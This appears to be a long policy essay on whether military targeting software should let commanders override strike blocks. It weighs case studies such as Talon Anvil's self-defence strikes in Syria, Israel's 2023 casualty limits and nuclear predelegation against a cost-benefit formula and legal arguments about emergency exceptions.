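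Senior US commanders do not seem to share Hegseth's view of the civilian-protection programme. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) describes a poll that gave the commanders three options: cutting 65% of the staff, keeping a small central office or closing the programme. Rose told NPR that all the commanders rejected the cuts and said the programme helped them do their jobs. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands also told the inspector general that cutting it would increase the risk to troops and missions, partly because attacks on misidentified targets waste munitions.

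That evidence answers only part of the objection. The programme gives commanders better information before a strike and reviews harm afterwards, and they may value the information more than the review. None of them was commenting on personal sanctions for overrides, and a general at headquarters may see review differently from a captain under fire.

A force can reduce the fear without giving up review by judging commanders on what they knew at the time and treating an honest, well-recorded mistake as a reason for training. The 2023 instruction already directs commands to leave out findings about individuals' accountability when they share lessons from investigations. Reviewers should also examine refusals and delays. If two soldiers had died during the 24 minutes between the block on the clinic and the strike, reviewers would need to ask whether the duty officer could have checked the radar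 sooner.

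## When wartime exceptions spread and when they stayed rare

No armed force appears to have published figures on how often its commanders override limits encoded in software. The closest evidence comes from exceptions to rules that people applied themselves. In Syria, a US unit used a self-defence exception to avoid the usual approval for strikes. The Israeli military raised the number of civilian deaths its officers could risk, and Israeli interrogators came to treat a criminal defence as permission their superiors could grant in advance. By contrast, President Dwight Eisenhower gave American commanders authority to fire nuclear weapons without asking him, and none of them ever used it.

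### Self-defence strikes in Syria

The United States dropped about 112,000 bombs and missiles on Islamic State in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2019. New York Times reporter Dave Philipps described the usual limits on these strikes in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*. A unit had to watch a target long enough to check for civilians and find signs of enemy activity. A commander then decided whether the strike met the rules, sometimes with a lawyer beside him. This could take minutes, or weeks for an important target.

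A self-defence exception let a unit skip these steps and fire if the enemy was about to kill US or allied troops. Its main user was Talon Anvil, a secret cell of about 20 people, most of them from the Army's Delta Force. Philipps estimates that the cell launched 80% to 90% of the strikes.

The commander with authority over targets often told the cell to wait or refused permission. According to Philipps, the cell responded by calling most of its strikes self-defence, including some on people far behind the front who were only loosely connected to supplying the enemy. Officials told the Times that this was an improper use of the exception (Stars and Stripes, 2021). The exception could stretch this far because it depended on how imminent a threat had to be. If it is self-defence to strike a fighter who is driving towards the front and may attack allied troops tomorrow, then a strike on almost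 any fighter qualifies.

Larry Lewis, the civilian-casualty analyst, found that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose every year Talon Anvil operated there, reaching ten times the rate of similar operations in Afghanistan. But the rules and the fighting were also changing. Commanders had already gained more freedom to approve risky strikes, and in early 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis proposed a more aggressive campaign. Airwars notes that reported civilian deaths across Iraq and Syria rose six-fold in the following month. There also appears to be no public count of self-defence strikes by year, so the claim that they spread rests mainly on accounts from officials who worked with Talon Anvil.

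Some of those officials objected at the time. Pilots refused to drop bombs on targets they thought too risky for civilians, and intelligence analysts in the United States argued with the cell by telephone. Others, Philipps reports, argued that a more cautious campaign might have taken eight years instead of four and left more people to suffer under Islamic State. That is a serious case for fast, aggressive bombing, but it supports openly changing the approval rules rather than calling strikes self-defence when they were not.

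Reviews did little to correct the practice, because the units that ordered strikes often assessed the civilian casualties themselves. In March 2017, Talon Anvil had a drone crew drop a 500-pound bomb on a building in the village of Karama. The crew saw women and children stumble out, counted more than two dozen people dead or badly injured, and reported it at once. When the Times later asked about the strike, Central Command replied that no such event had happened. The military counted about 1,400 civilian deaths for the war, while Philipps cited an outside estimate of about 7,000.

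### The strike at Baghuz

One self-defence strike received a thorough review. On 18 March 2019, Islamic State fighters in their last pocket of territory, near the Syrian town of Baghuz, attacked the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a US-backed militia. After hours of fighting, an SDF unit in danger of being overrun asked for air support.

Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* reprints Central Command's 2021 account with critical notes. In that account, the SDF reported the area clear, and the nearest US special forces said they could see no civilians. The only US drone still overhead had standard-definition video, and the strike cell did not know that a coalition drone with high-definition video was also there. An F-15 then dropped three 500-pound bombs. Central Command had at first reported two 2,000-pound bombs and one smaller one.

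Staff at the US air operations centre in Qatar were watching high-definition video. Philipps reports that they saw women, children and wounded people sheltering by the river, away from any fighting. When the first bomb hit, one analyst typed into a group chat that it had just killed 50 women and children.

After the Times published its investigation in November 2021, the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, appointed General Michael Garrett to examine the case. Garrett and a committee of 20 went through 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. Garrett's unclassified summary, the U.S. Army's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), contradicts the Times on the main points. Garrett found that the ground commander had acted within the rules of engagement and the law of war. The commander had repeatedly received mistaken confirmation that no civilians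 were in the area, and he was not to blame for the error. Garrett also found no evidence that anyone had tried to conceal the strike.

The number of civilians killed remains unclear. Central Command's earlier investigators counted at least 16 fighters and four civilians killed, and could not classify more than 60 other casualties. Middle East Eye reported that Garrett's reviewers counted 52 fighters and four civilians killed. His summary does not explain how the reviewers classified people whom the earlier investigators could not.

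Garrett judged the commander on what he knew at the time, which is the correct legal standard. But this doesn't explain why the commander knew so little. Central Command later required high-definition video for similar strikes and told strike cells to coordinate with any coalition drones in the area. The notes in Just Security treat these changes as an admission that the force could have taken such precautions earlier. That conclusion is too strong for the video, because the better-equipped US drones had used up their weapons and left. It is better supported for coordination with the coalition drone, which was already overhead.

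Garrett found that several levels of command had broken reporting policy. Reports were late, and nobody took the steps needed to close the case, so the strike never appeared in the Pentagon's reports to Congress. A former evaluator for the inspector general disputed this account, saying "We believe there was no reporting," according to Common Dreams (2022). Under either account, senior commanders went more than two years without completing their review.

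Garrett's summary rejects the Times's allegations only as they relate to the strikes of 18 March, so it doesn't settle whether Talon Anvil misused the self-defence exception on other days. A lawful strike can also be part of an abusive pattern, which reviewers will miss if they examine strikes one at a time.

VOA reports that scrutiny of civilian deaths led Austin to order a plan for preventing them. In 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general said the department had not fully met the plan's 11 objectives.

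### Israel's order of 7 October 2023

In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli military approved many strikes only if officers expected no civilian deaths. Officers could sometimes risk up to five deaths, and only rarely ten or more. The military's procedures had four levels, allowing for zero, five, ten or 20 civilian deaths.

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas-led fighters had entered southern Israel, Israel's military leadership made the highest level of permitted risk to civilians the standard one. Mid-ranking officers could now risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking fighter. They needed a senior commander's approval if the target was too close to a sensitive site, such as a school. Senior generals or political leaders approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that each endangered more than 100 civilians. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb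 Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, made the order public.

A senior officer told the Times that the leadership believed Israel's existence was at risk and feared a second invasion from Lebanon. According to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, he said the military let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, a decision normally made by senior commanders, because it wanted to carry out thousands of them in a short time.

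The order replaced the old limit, as the Pentagon's looser rules against Islamic State had from late 2015, so officers didn't need an override to exceed it. The new limit was the same for a rocket factory as for a lookout, although proportionality depends on the value of the target.

Two attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, show the effect. In 2014, before attacking his home, the air force telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023, it gave no warning before attacking a house he was visiting, and killed him and 20 members of his family.

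Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the war, more than in the next eight months combined. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. These totals reflect both the size of the war and the new rule, and the rule's separate effect is hard to estimate.

A second order, late on 8 October, let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. This would have allowed 25 strikes a day at 20 civilians per strike, or 100 at the earlier limit of five. Military officials called the daily limit a precaution, while Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, warned that officers might see it as a quota. The leadership removed it two days later, so officers could approve as many strikes as they considered lawful.

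The limit of 20 also relied on a poor estimate of how many people were inside a target. For many strikes, officers used mobile phone signals to estimate what share of a neighbourhood's residents had left, then assumed that the same share had left the target building. On 16 November 2023, Israel struck a house in Gaza City where 16 people had lived before the war. If four-fifths of the neighbourhood had left, this method would have put about three people inside, and software enforcing the 20-death limit would have allowed the strike. According to two surviving brothers, 52 people were inside because relatives had moved in, and at least 42 died.

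Kingsley reports that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, so officers could not compare their estimates with the actual death toll. Two officers are known to have lost their posts over the air campaign, both for a strike that killed foreign aid workers. When the investigation appeared in December 2024, a military panel was examining hundreds of strikes, but nobody had faced charges.

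Israel's military told the Times that it had changed its rules but had fought lawfully throughout. It cited the unprecedented scale of Hamas's attack and the militants' use of tunnels and habit of hiding among civilians. These reasons may explain why Israel needed to strike more targets, but not why it failed to count the dead afterwards.

### Tightening the rule during the war

Israel partly reversed the order while the war continued. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered that many civilians, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders.

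Munitions use fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November to under 2,500 a month from February to May. The new rules may account for part of this drop, but the air force was also short of guidance kits and conserving ammunition, and international criticism had grown. Senior US special operations officers began warning Israeli counterparts in November that their casualty estimates were inaccurate.

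Even after the rules were tightened, mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered up to ten civilians, a number that had been rare before the war. Every level of civilian risk from zero to 20 people had existed on paper before October 2023. The emergency changed which level officers treated as normal, and the tightening reversed only part of that change.

### Interrogations in Israel

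In 1987, an Israeli government commission accepted the use of "a moderate measure of physical pressure" by the Shin Bet, the domestic security service. On 6 September 1999, Israel's Supreme Court ruled in *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. State of Israel* that the Shin Bet had no authority to use physical methods such as violent shaking and painful positions.

The judges still accepted that an interrogator prosecuted for using force to stop an imminent attack might plead necessity, a criminal defence for people who break the law to prevent serious harm. This came close to the theory that officials should break the law openly and answer for it afterwards. The judges said the government could not use the defence to authorise force, because it concerns one person's unplanned response to an emergency.

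Weeks later, the attorney general issued guidelines on when he might decline to prosecute. He expected the service to have internal rules on whom an interrogator should consult and who should authorise the interrogator's actions. A superior could now consider beforehand a question that the judges had left to a criminal court after the event, and an interrogator with that superior's approval had much less reason to fear a trial.

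In July 2002, the newspaper Haaretz reported that the service had used exceptional methods on 90 detainees since the judgment. But a Palestinian uprising had begun in September 2000, so the service also had far more attacks to prevent. There appears to be no official yearly count that would show how much of this use was due to the uprising.

By the late 2010s, the group that brought the 1999 case had counted more than 1,000 complaints against interrogators, none of which had led to an indictment. In 2017 and 2018, the Supreme Court rejected petitions to prosecute interrogators in two cases. The state regards these as cases of necessity, while critics see a system of permission that the 1999 judgment had ruled out. The critics read the judgment more accurately, because agents who know beforehand whom to ask for permission are following a procedure rather than improvising. International law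 also allows no emergency exception to the ban on torture, so no official could lawfully grant one.

### Authority to use nuclear weapons without the president

In the 1950s, US policy required the president's approval before anyone used a nuclear weapon. A surprise attack might kill him or cut off communications, so Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to respond with nuclear weapons without further approval. Historians call this predelegation. He approved general guidelines in May 1957, and officials then spent years drafting detailed instructions.

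*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower limited commanders' advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The instructions listed major attack scenarios, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a major assault on an area that large US forces occupied abroad, and excluded minor clashes. Only top commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe, held the authority, and only until they could reach the president or his successor. Eisenhower wanted nobody to assume this authority "through accident or misinformation", and thought that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out".

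The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* reproduces part of one commander's instructions. After a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States, he had to comply with any applicable international agreements when using nuclear weapons from friendly foreign territory. He also had to warn his bomber crews that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets, which left the president some chance to stop a response the commander had already begun.

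No commander used the authority, but it spread to more people. Admiral Harry Felt, who led US forces in the Pacific, lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day. He reportedly passed the authority to the next level of command for times when his own headquarters was out of contact. Communications failures were routine, so the weapons stayed unused because the other condition, a major attack, was never met.

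By 1968, the instructions called for an almost automatic full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China after a surprise attack, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified documents. They also called for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. In October 1968, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a limited response and answering conventional attacks with conventional weapons. The Archive's record of the meeting shows that the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called the existing arrangement "dangerous". The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes.

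Nobody had used the exception, so this review found the danger by examining its terms. The review was secret, and the authority's existence became public only in the early 1980s, so public scrutiny cannot explain why nobody had used it. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported in 1998 that, according to some sources, elements of predelegation still existed.

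The 11 years without use between Eisenhower's guidelines and Johnson's changes are weak evidence that the terms were safe. Even with a 24% chance of use each year, there would have been about a one in 20 chance of no use in 11 years. The Soviet attack that the instructions were meant for never came, so nobody learned whether commanders would have kept to the terms.

### What separates the two groups

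The table compares the exceptions on points that a force could control when designing an override, and on how often the occasion arose, which the force mostly could not control.

| Exception | How often the occasion arose | Who decided that it had arisen | What ended it | Who bore most of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence strikes in Syria | Often, and more often under a loose reading | The cell that wanted the strike | Each strike used it up | Civilians near the target |
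| Israel's limit of 20 | Every strike, because it became the standard | The military leadership, once for all strikes | A later order | Civilians near the target |
| Interrogations under necessity | Whenever officials believed an attack was imminent | Superiors in the same service | Each approval covered one interrogation | The detainee |
| Nuclear predelegation | Never | The commander whose forces or country were under attack | Contact with the president | Both countries, including the commander's own |

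Some wartime exceptions spread while others stayed rare probably mostly because the occasions for using them differed in frequency. Troops at war face danger every day, and so do interrogators during a bombing campaign. By contrast, a major attack on the United States would be a single, enormous event. US nuclear plants also seem to make few emergency departures from their licences, partly because they have few emergencies.

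Limiting an exception to one action did not stop it spreading. Each of Talon Anvil's self-defence strikes in Syria was a separate decision, but the cell could claim self-defence again for the next target. An override that returns to "blocked" after every strike would have the same weakness if commanders could keep entering "taking fire" and nobody checked. Headquarters could have found the targets far from the front line by comparing a sample of the cell's self-defence claims with a map, without judging whether each strike was lawful.

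Prior approval also did not prevent exceptions from spreading when the approver wanted the same result as the person asking. The interrogators' superiors were trying to stop the same attacks as the interrogators. In Israel's air war, the leadership approved all strikes up to the new limit in advance, so a second officer had no separate decision to check. Eisenhower's situation was different because he was limiting his own power and would bear the consequences of a commander's mistake.

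It also mattered whether people could use an exception while normal approval was available. Talon Anvil's members could wait for a commander who often refused, or use a label that let them fire at once. A nuclear commander had no such choice while the president could be reached, because the emergency authority lapsed as soon as communication was possible. A force could apply the same condition to an override by disabling the emergency route whenever the normal approver can answer in time.

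### How much so few cases can prove

These cases became known because something went wrong, somebody complained, or researchers spent years obtaining documents. An exception that a careful commander used twice in a long war would rarely make the news. Suppose armed forces created 100 exceptions, of which 20 spread and 80 stayed rare. If journalists and researchers found half of those that spread and one in 40 of those that stayed rare, the public would know of ten that spread and two that did not. Of the known exceptions, 83% would have spread, compared with 20% of all exceptions.

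The cases show that wartime exceptions can spread even in forces with lawyers, approval procedures and a duty to report civilian harm, but not how often this happens. The evidence on what keeps an exception rare is weaker, because the best example was never tested. Israel's tightening shows that a force can restrict an exception again during a war, but it did so under several pressures at once and did not fully restore the old limits.

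The evidence from the 2026 war with Iran does not yet show whether overrides spread or stayed rare. If the CNN report is correct, commanders dismissed alerts about old target records to save time, which resembles Talon Anvil's reason for avoiding approval. Judging whether this was an isolated decision or a habit requires the number of alerts the system raised and the number commanders dismissed. The Pentagon does not appear to have published either number.

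## Judging whether the override should be built

An override saves lives by lifting false blocks, but commanders may also use it to lift correct ones, which leads to deaths. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many blocks are false and how well commanders can identify them. A short calculation shows roughly how accurate commanders would have to be.

### Counting gains and losses

Suppose a system produces *B* blocks during a campaign. The other quantities are:

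- *w*, the share of blocks that are false
- *u_f*, the share of false blocks that commanders override
- *u_c*, the share of correct blocks that commanders override
- *b*, the benefit of each lawful attack that the override restores
- *h*, the harm of each unlawful attack that the override releases

The net effect of the override is

*B* × [*w* × *u_f* × *b* − (1 − *w*) × *u_c* × *h*]

Suppose, as an illustration, that 5% of 1,000 blocks are false and that an unlawful attack does as much harm as a lawful one does good (*b* = *h*). There are then 50 false blocks and 950 correct ones, or 19 correct blocks for every false one. The override therefore does more good than harm only if commanders are more than 19 times as likely to override a false block as a correct one.

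| False blocks overridden | Correct blocks overridden | Lawful attacks restored | Unlawful attacks released | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | +21 |
| 80% | 4.2% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 | −55 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | 475 | −450 |

In the third row, commanders are right about most blocks of both kinds, and the override still does more harm than good.

The required ratio also depends on how the harm done by an unlawful attack compares with the good done by a lawful one. If the harm is three times as great as the good, the ratio rises from 19 to 57. If the good is ten times as great as the harm, because each lawful attack would save a ship and its crew, the ratio falls to 1.9.

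A force that doesn't know which overrides were justified can still learn from how many there were. If commanders override 100 of the 1,000 blocks, at most 50 of those can be false, so the override cannot do more good than harm when *b* = *h*. In the earlier examples, commanders overrode half of all blocks, which at *b* = *h* could do more good than harm only if more than a quarter of all blocks were false.

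A second officer with separate evidence can improve the ratio. Suppose commanders ask to override 80% of false blocks and 20% of correct ones, a ratio of four. If the second officer approves 90% of the requests to override false blocks and 15% of the requests to override correct ones, the ratio rises to 24, and the override allows 36 lawful attacks and about 28 unlawful ones. If the second officer instead approves 95% of both kinds of request, the ratio stays at four, and the override allows about 180 unlawful attacks.

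### Suspensions and better software

A period suspension with no other check makes the two rates equal, because it removes the limit for every target in its scope. With *u_f* = *u_c* and *b* = *h*, the suspension does more good than harm only if more than half of all blocks are false, and the force should repair or withdraw software that is wrong that often. If 5% of blocks are false, suspending the limit for the whole campaign would allow 50 lawful attacks and 950 unlawful ones. Planners who check each target themselves would do better, but they would be doing the software's checks by hand.

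Improving the software weakens the case for an override. Suppose staff correct 40 of the 50 wrong entries, leaving ten false blocks and 950 correct ones. Commanders who override 80% of the false blocks and 2% of the correct ones would then allow eight lawful attacks and 19 unlawful ones, a net loss of 11. Before the corrections, the same override rates would have allowed 40 lawful attacks and 19 unlawful ones, a net gain of 21.

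Commanders might become more careful about overriding as the blocks become more reliable, because an officer who has seen no false blocks this week may be less likely to doubt the next one than an officer who has seen ten. If commanders override fewer than 0.8% of correct blocks, the override still does more good than harm. But a force should not assume that they will, and it has reason to reconsider the override each time it improves its data.

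### What the count cannot justify

Even if an override does more good than harm on average, the law does not allow a commander to release an attack known to be unlawful. In the first row of the table, the net gain of 21 would not excuse any of the 19 unlawful attacks. The formula is useful for judging a design before anyone knows which blocks will be false.

Building an override that someone might misuse is not necessarily unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article on autonomous weapons, argues that the rule of distinction mainly governs how forces use weapons, so a weapon is not illegal just because it might hit the wrong target. The same reasoning would apply to an override. But a state that expected its override to allow 95 unlawful attacks for every 40 lawful ones would struggle to explain how it was ensuring respect for the Geneva Conventions.

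The article also explains why the law expects different things of people with different information. Soldiers clearing a trench may hear an enemy screaming and see that he has lost his weapon, while a helicopter crew overhead may have no way to know. A commander who has read a block warning is more like the soldiers than the crew, because even a mistaken warning is a reason to look again.

### Approvals that get harder to renew

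Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether the law should provide for emergencies in advance. Most of the debate concerns governments facing terrorism, but it covers the main options for an override.

Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes that after a major terrorist attack, a government could use emergency powers, such as detention without the usual evidence, for only a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not in session. A majority vote could then extend the powers for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. After about half a year, just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

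Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all government documents. A public inquiry would follow every emergency. He thinks politicians will discard civil liberties if these seem to prevent a government from acting at all, and that a planned exception is safer than an improvised one. He would still prohibit many extreme measures.

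A force could copy the rising threshold by requiring a higher authority to approve each renewal. A colonel might relax a policy limit for six hours and a regional commander for the next day, after which only the defense secretary could extend the relaxation. This would slow renewals but wouldn't necessarily make the people approving them more sceptical. An opposition politician can gain by exposing abuse, whereas a general who exposes a subordinate's bad strikes may embarrass the whole command.

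Votes would not protect the people at risk. Ackerman expected his system to do less for Arab and Muslim minorities in the United States than in Europe, where they were a larger share of the population. Civilians in an enemy town have no votes in the attacker's legislature.

Ackerman takes another safeguard from the Roman Republic, whose consuls could appoint a dictator in a crisis but could not choose themselves. The dictator's term was limited to six months and could not be renewed. By Ackerman's account, Rome had about 90 dictators in 300 years, and none broke the term limit. He thinks the model is impractical for modern governments, but its separation of roles suits an override well, because the officer who declares the emergency does not have to be the one who gains power from it.

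*The anti-emergency Constitution*, by Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, objects to the idea that the Constitution should have gaps during which leaders do whatever they think will save the nation. This objection is weaker against overriding a policy limit, because the law still applies when a force relaxes its own policy. It is decisive against overriding IHL, because the rules on attacks contain no such gap.

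### Asking permission first

In *The Torture Warrant*, Alan Dershowitz (2004) says he is generally against torture, but he believes officials already use it and would certainly use it to stop an imminent mass attack. He therefore asks whether it would be better to make them get a warrant, which would create a record and make someone accountable. A similar rule for military overrides would require a commander to get permission before releasing a blocked strike.

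Critics expect that permitting a practice will make it more common. Dershowitz quotes Judge Richard Posner, who would keep the ban and quietly leave it unenforced in extreme cases: "Having been regularized, the practice will become regular." He also quotes Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu*, the 1944 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. Jackson warned that once a court approves an emergency measure, the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use.

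Dershowitz replies that an extra check should reduce the number of cases. In the early 1960s an attorney general could approve a national security wiretap without a judge, and the Kennedy administration allegedly tapped Martin Luther King's phones. Dershowitz thinks no agent today would even request a warrant on such weak grounds. He also cites Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student detained shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Government lawyers did not seek a warrant in his case because they expected a judge to refuse.

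The Moussaoui example also shows a drawback of the check. Some critics blame the warrant requirement for deterring a search that might have helped prevent the attacks. In the formula, having to ask permission can reduce overrides of false blocks as well as correct ones, so it helps only if it reduces overrides of correct blocks much more than overrides of false ones.

Elaine Scarry (2004), in *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz*, doubts that judges would refuse many requests. She points out that the US court for foreign intelligence surveillance had declined one of an estimated 25,000 requests in 25 years. Dershowitz's answer to this kind of argument is that agents may not bother to submit weak requests. The figure is consistent with both explanations. If a force's officers approved 99% of override requests, that rate would be just as ambiguous, and the force would have to examine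 a random sample of the approved strikes to find out whether commanders were asking only when they should.

Scarry also argues that a warrant can weaken later review. Search warrants have historically protected officials from trespass suits, and a torturer with a warrant could say that a judge had already approved the torture. A commander could say the same about a second officer's approval of a strike. To prevent this, the approval would have to count only as permission to use the software, leaving the commander fully responsible for the strike.

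Dershowitz told New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) that a president who considers torture essential to save thousands of lives "ought to be on the line" and should have to sign the warrant personally. This demand for personal responsibility brings him closer to scholars who would keep the ban on torture and make officials answer for breaking it.

### Breaking the rule openly

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross argues against writing emergency exceptions into the law. He proposes that an official who thinks a catastrophe requires breaking a rule should break it, admit it publicly and let the people judge the act afterwards. They might punish the official through the courts or at an election, or approve the act by passing a law that protects the official from liability. Gross believes this keeps the rule intact, whereas emergency exceptions tend to remain in the law and spread to ordinary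 cases.

In 1804 the Supreme Court held Captain Little, a US naval officer, liable for an unlawful act even though he had followed the president's instructions. Congress later covered his liability without declaring the act lawful, so the rule remained in force.

The uncertainty is meant to deter officials, since an official who cannot count on forgiveness will break the rule only when the stakes seem high enough. Scarry similarly argues that someone who is sure enough to torture a prisoner, but not sure enough to risk prison for it, should reconsider how sure they are. A commander could apply the same test in seconds when the system blocks a strike.

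This test would catch a careless commander but not a sincere one who has been misinformed. It might also stop some lawful strikes, since a captain may reasonably fear a trial even when the evidence is good. The threat of trial weakens if forgiveness is routine. Gross acknowledges that when US officials are sued personally for violating constitutional rights, the government is practically guaranteed to pay.

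Software creates another difficulty for Gross's proposal, because a commander can disobey a law but not a program that will not release the weapon. The force would have to leave some way around the block, such as a sealed switch that regulations forbid anyone to use. That switch would itself be an override. If the program wrongly blocked a lawful attack, the commander would have to break regulations to carry it out and then seek forgiveness, which commanders should not have to do for lawful acts.

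The larger problem is who judges the official. Gross leaves the decision to the official's own public, which did not suffer the harm and may be frightened and angry. He notes that victims could still receive compensation if the public approves, and that officials would also have to explain themselves to other governments. But under IHL, a state remains responsible for its army's unlawful attack on foreign civilians even if its voters forgive the attack. The proposal also depends on officials being honest, and they can easily keep a strike on a distant town secret.

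### No exception at all

According to Scarry, the philosopher Henry Shue would keep the prohibition on torture without exception. If the rare case that people imagine ever happened, the torturer would have to convince a jury that the circumstances were exceptional. Scarry adds that nobody should act expecting to be let off, and that a wrong act remains wrong even if the person felt they had to do it.

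She also objects to the usual example of a captured terrorist who knows where a bomb is, because it assumes that the interrogators know they have the right person. She reports that in the two and a half years after September 2001, the United States detained 5,000 foreign nationals as terrorism suspects and charged three of them with terrorism-related acts. Two of the three were acquitted. Interrogators who tortured everyone they suspected would therefore mostly torture people who knew nothing. An override has the same problem when correct blocks greatly outnumber false ones, because most of the blocks it lifts could be correct.

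Shue's position is right for the rules that nobody may suspend. Torture and deliberate attacks on civilians are never lawful, so blocking them is never a false block. This puts *w* at zero, and under the formula an override can then only do harm.

A block on a particular building differs from an absolute rule against attacking patients because the software may have the facts about the building wrong. The rule can therefore stay absolute even if the system includes a way to challenge the database.

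A team on permanent duty could check disputed entries and correct them within minutes, without an override. Fewer lawful strikes would then need an override, so its possible benefit would be smaller. However, the team would need staff and communications, and a unit whose radios are jammed could not reach it.

### An override only towards restraint

A force could also build a control that lets a human stop any attack the software allows, but not release one it blocks.

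An argument about autonomous weapons supports the first half of this design. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that such weapons might follow IHL better than soldiers do. They still object to using them without meaningful human control, meaning that a person can intervene in the targeting decision during an engagement. IHL never requires anyone to attack, so soldiers can choose to hold back, but a machine that attacked every lawful target would eliminate that restraint.

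They illustrate this with George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. A weapon programmed to recognise enemy soldiers would have fired. Orwell could lawfully have shot the man too, but he didn't, partly because the trousers made him see a fellow human being instead of a Fascist.

Critics reply that soldiers also act out of anger and cruelty, so human discretion can lead to deaths as well as prevent them. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge this, but their argument is based on the freedom to choose rather than on compassion alone. A one-way control would largely avoid the criticism, because an angry soldier could use it only to hold fire.

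Orwell used his freedom to hold fire. His example is a good reason for an abort button, but it gives little support to an override that allows more force, even though someone might argue that if human judgment matters, commanders should be able to use it to increase force as well as to restrain it.

The weakness of the one-way design is that blocking a strike can also get people killed. If rockets are killing soldiers and the system wrongly blocks a lawful strike, the soldiers must do without it. They might have cover, another target to strike or time to get the block corrected, but sometimes they will have none of these.

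### If troops switch the system off

The commander's best argument for an override is that troops with no lawful way to lift a false block may switch off the whole system, losing every correct block as well. They might also enter the target under a false description or call in a weapon that the software does not control. An override would at least keep the system running and leave a record.

Dershowitz argues similarly that torture will happen anyway, so it is better to control it than to pretend it does not exist. There appears to be no public evidence that troops have disabled a targeting system because it wrongly blocked them. But the concern that they might is reasonable, because workers at Bayer bypassed interlocks to start their unit, and a US strike cell in Syria used a self-defence exception to avoid its normal approvals.

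We can use the formula to test this. The override in the third row of the table has a net loss of 55. Suppose that without it troops would keep the system off for a tenth of the campaign, with no other check on their strikes. Five lawful attacks and 95 unlawful ones would go ahead, for a net loss of 90. An override that ended this practice completely would therefore do less harm than having no override, though it would still do more harm than good. On these figures, the override is the less harmful choice whenever troops would otherwise keep the system off for more than about 6% of the campaign.

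The result changes if some troops keep switching the system off. If the override only halves this practice, the net loss is about 97, which is worse than having no override. Scarry raises the same problem with torture warrants, since officials who expect a refusal, or have already received one, can still torture in secret. Troops whose requests are refused would have the same reason as before to disable the software.

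A force can also deal with the workaround directly by correcting the records that make troops distrust the system and having the software alert headquarters when anyone turns it off. Making the weapons unusable without the software would be dangerous, because a computer fault could leave a unit defenceless.

Applied to unlawful attacks, the argument would also justify licensing any crime that a force's soldiers are likely to commit. The director of Amnesty International USA asked Dershowitz whether he would also favour warrants for police brutality and prisoner rape. He answered with "a heuristic 'yes'", provided that warrants would bring these practices under judicial control. The likelihood of workarounds is a good reason to give troops a fast route to lawful strikes, but it doesn't justify permitting attacks on civilians.

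### Who bears the risk

Hospitals and industrial plants provide most practical models for an override, so it matters whether their reasons for having one also apply in war. The table compares the people each limit protects with those who gain when someone lifts it.

| Override | Whom the limit protects | Who gains from lifting it | How the people at risk can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a patient's record in an emergency | The patient | Usually the patient | Complain to the hospital or a regulator |
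| Bypassing the interlocks at Bayer | Workers and neighbours | Mainly the company | Go to regulators, courts or elected officials |
| Departing from a nuclear licence in an emergency | The public | The public | Go to regulators, courts or elected officials |
| Keeping a warship's radar on despite overheating | The crew and equipment | The crew | Object within the navy |
| Releasing a blocked strike on a clinic | Patients and staff | The troops under fire | Usually no way to before the strike, and few ways afterwards |

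The medical comparison fails because a doctor's override of the limits on opening an unconscious patient's record is justified by what that patient would probably want. Patients in a clinic under attack would hardly choose the strike for their own sake. Their suffering is "wholly borne by someone else", as Scarry writes of torture.

Setting *b* equal to *h* in the formula gives equal weight to the lives on both sides, but the force that gains from the strike chooses the weights. If its officers count harm to foreign civilians at half its real value, they will think the override is worthwhile at a ratio of 9.5 instead of 19. They could honestly conclude that it does more good than harm when it does not.

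Bayer is the closest civilian match, but its neighbours lived under the same government as the company and could demand an investigation.

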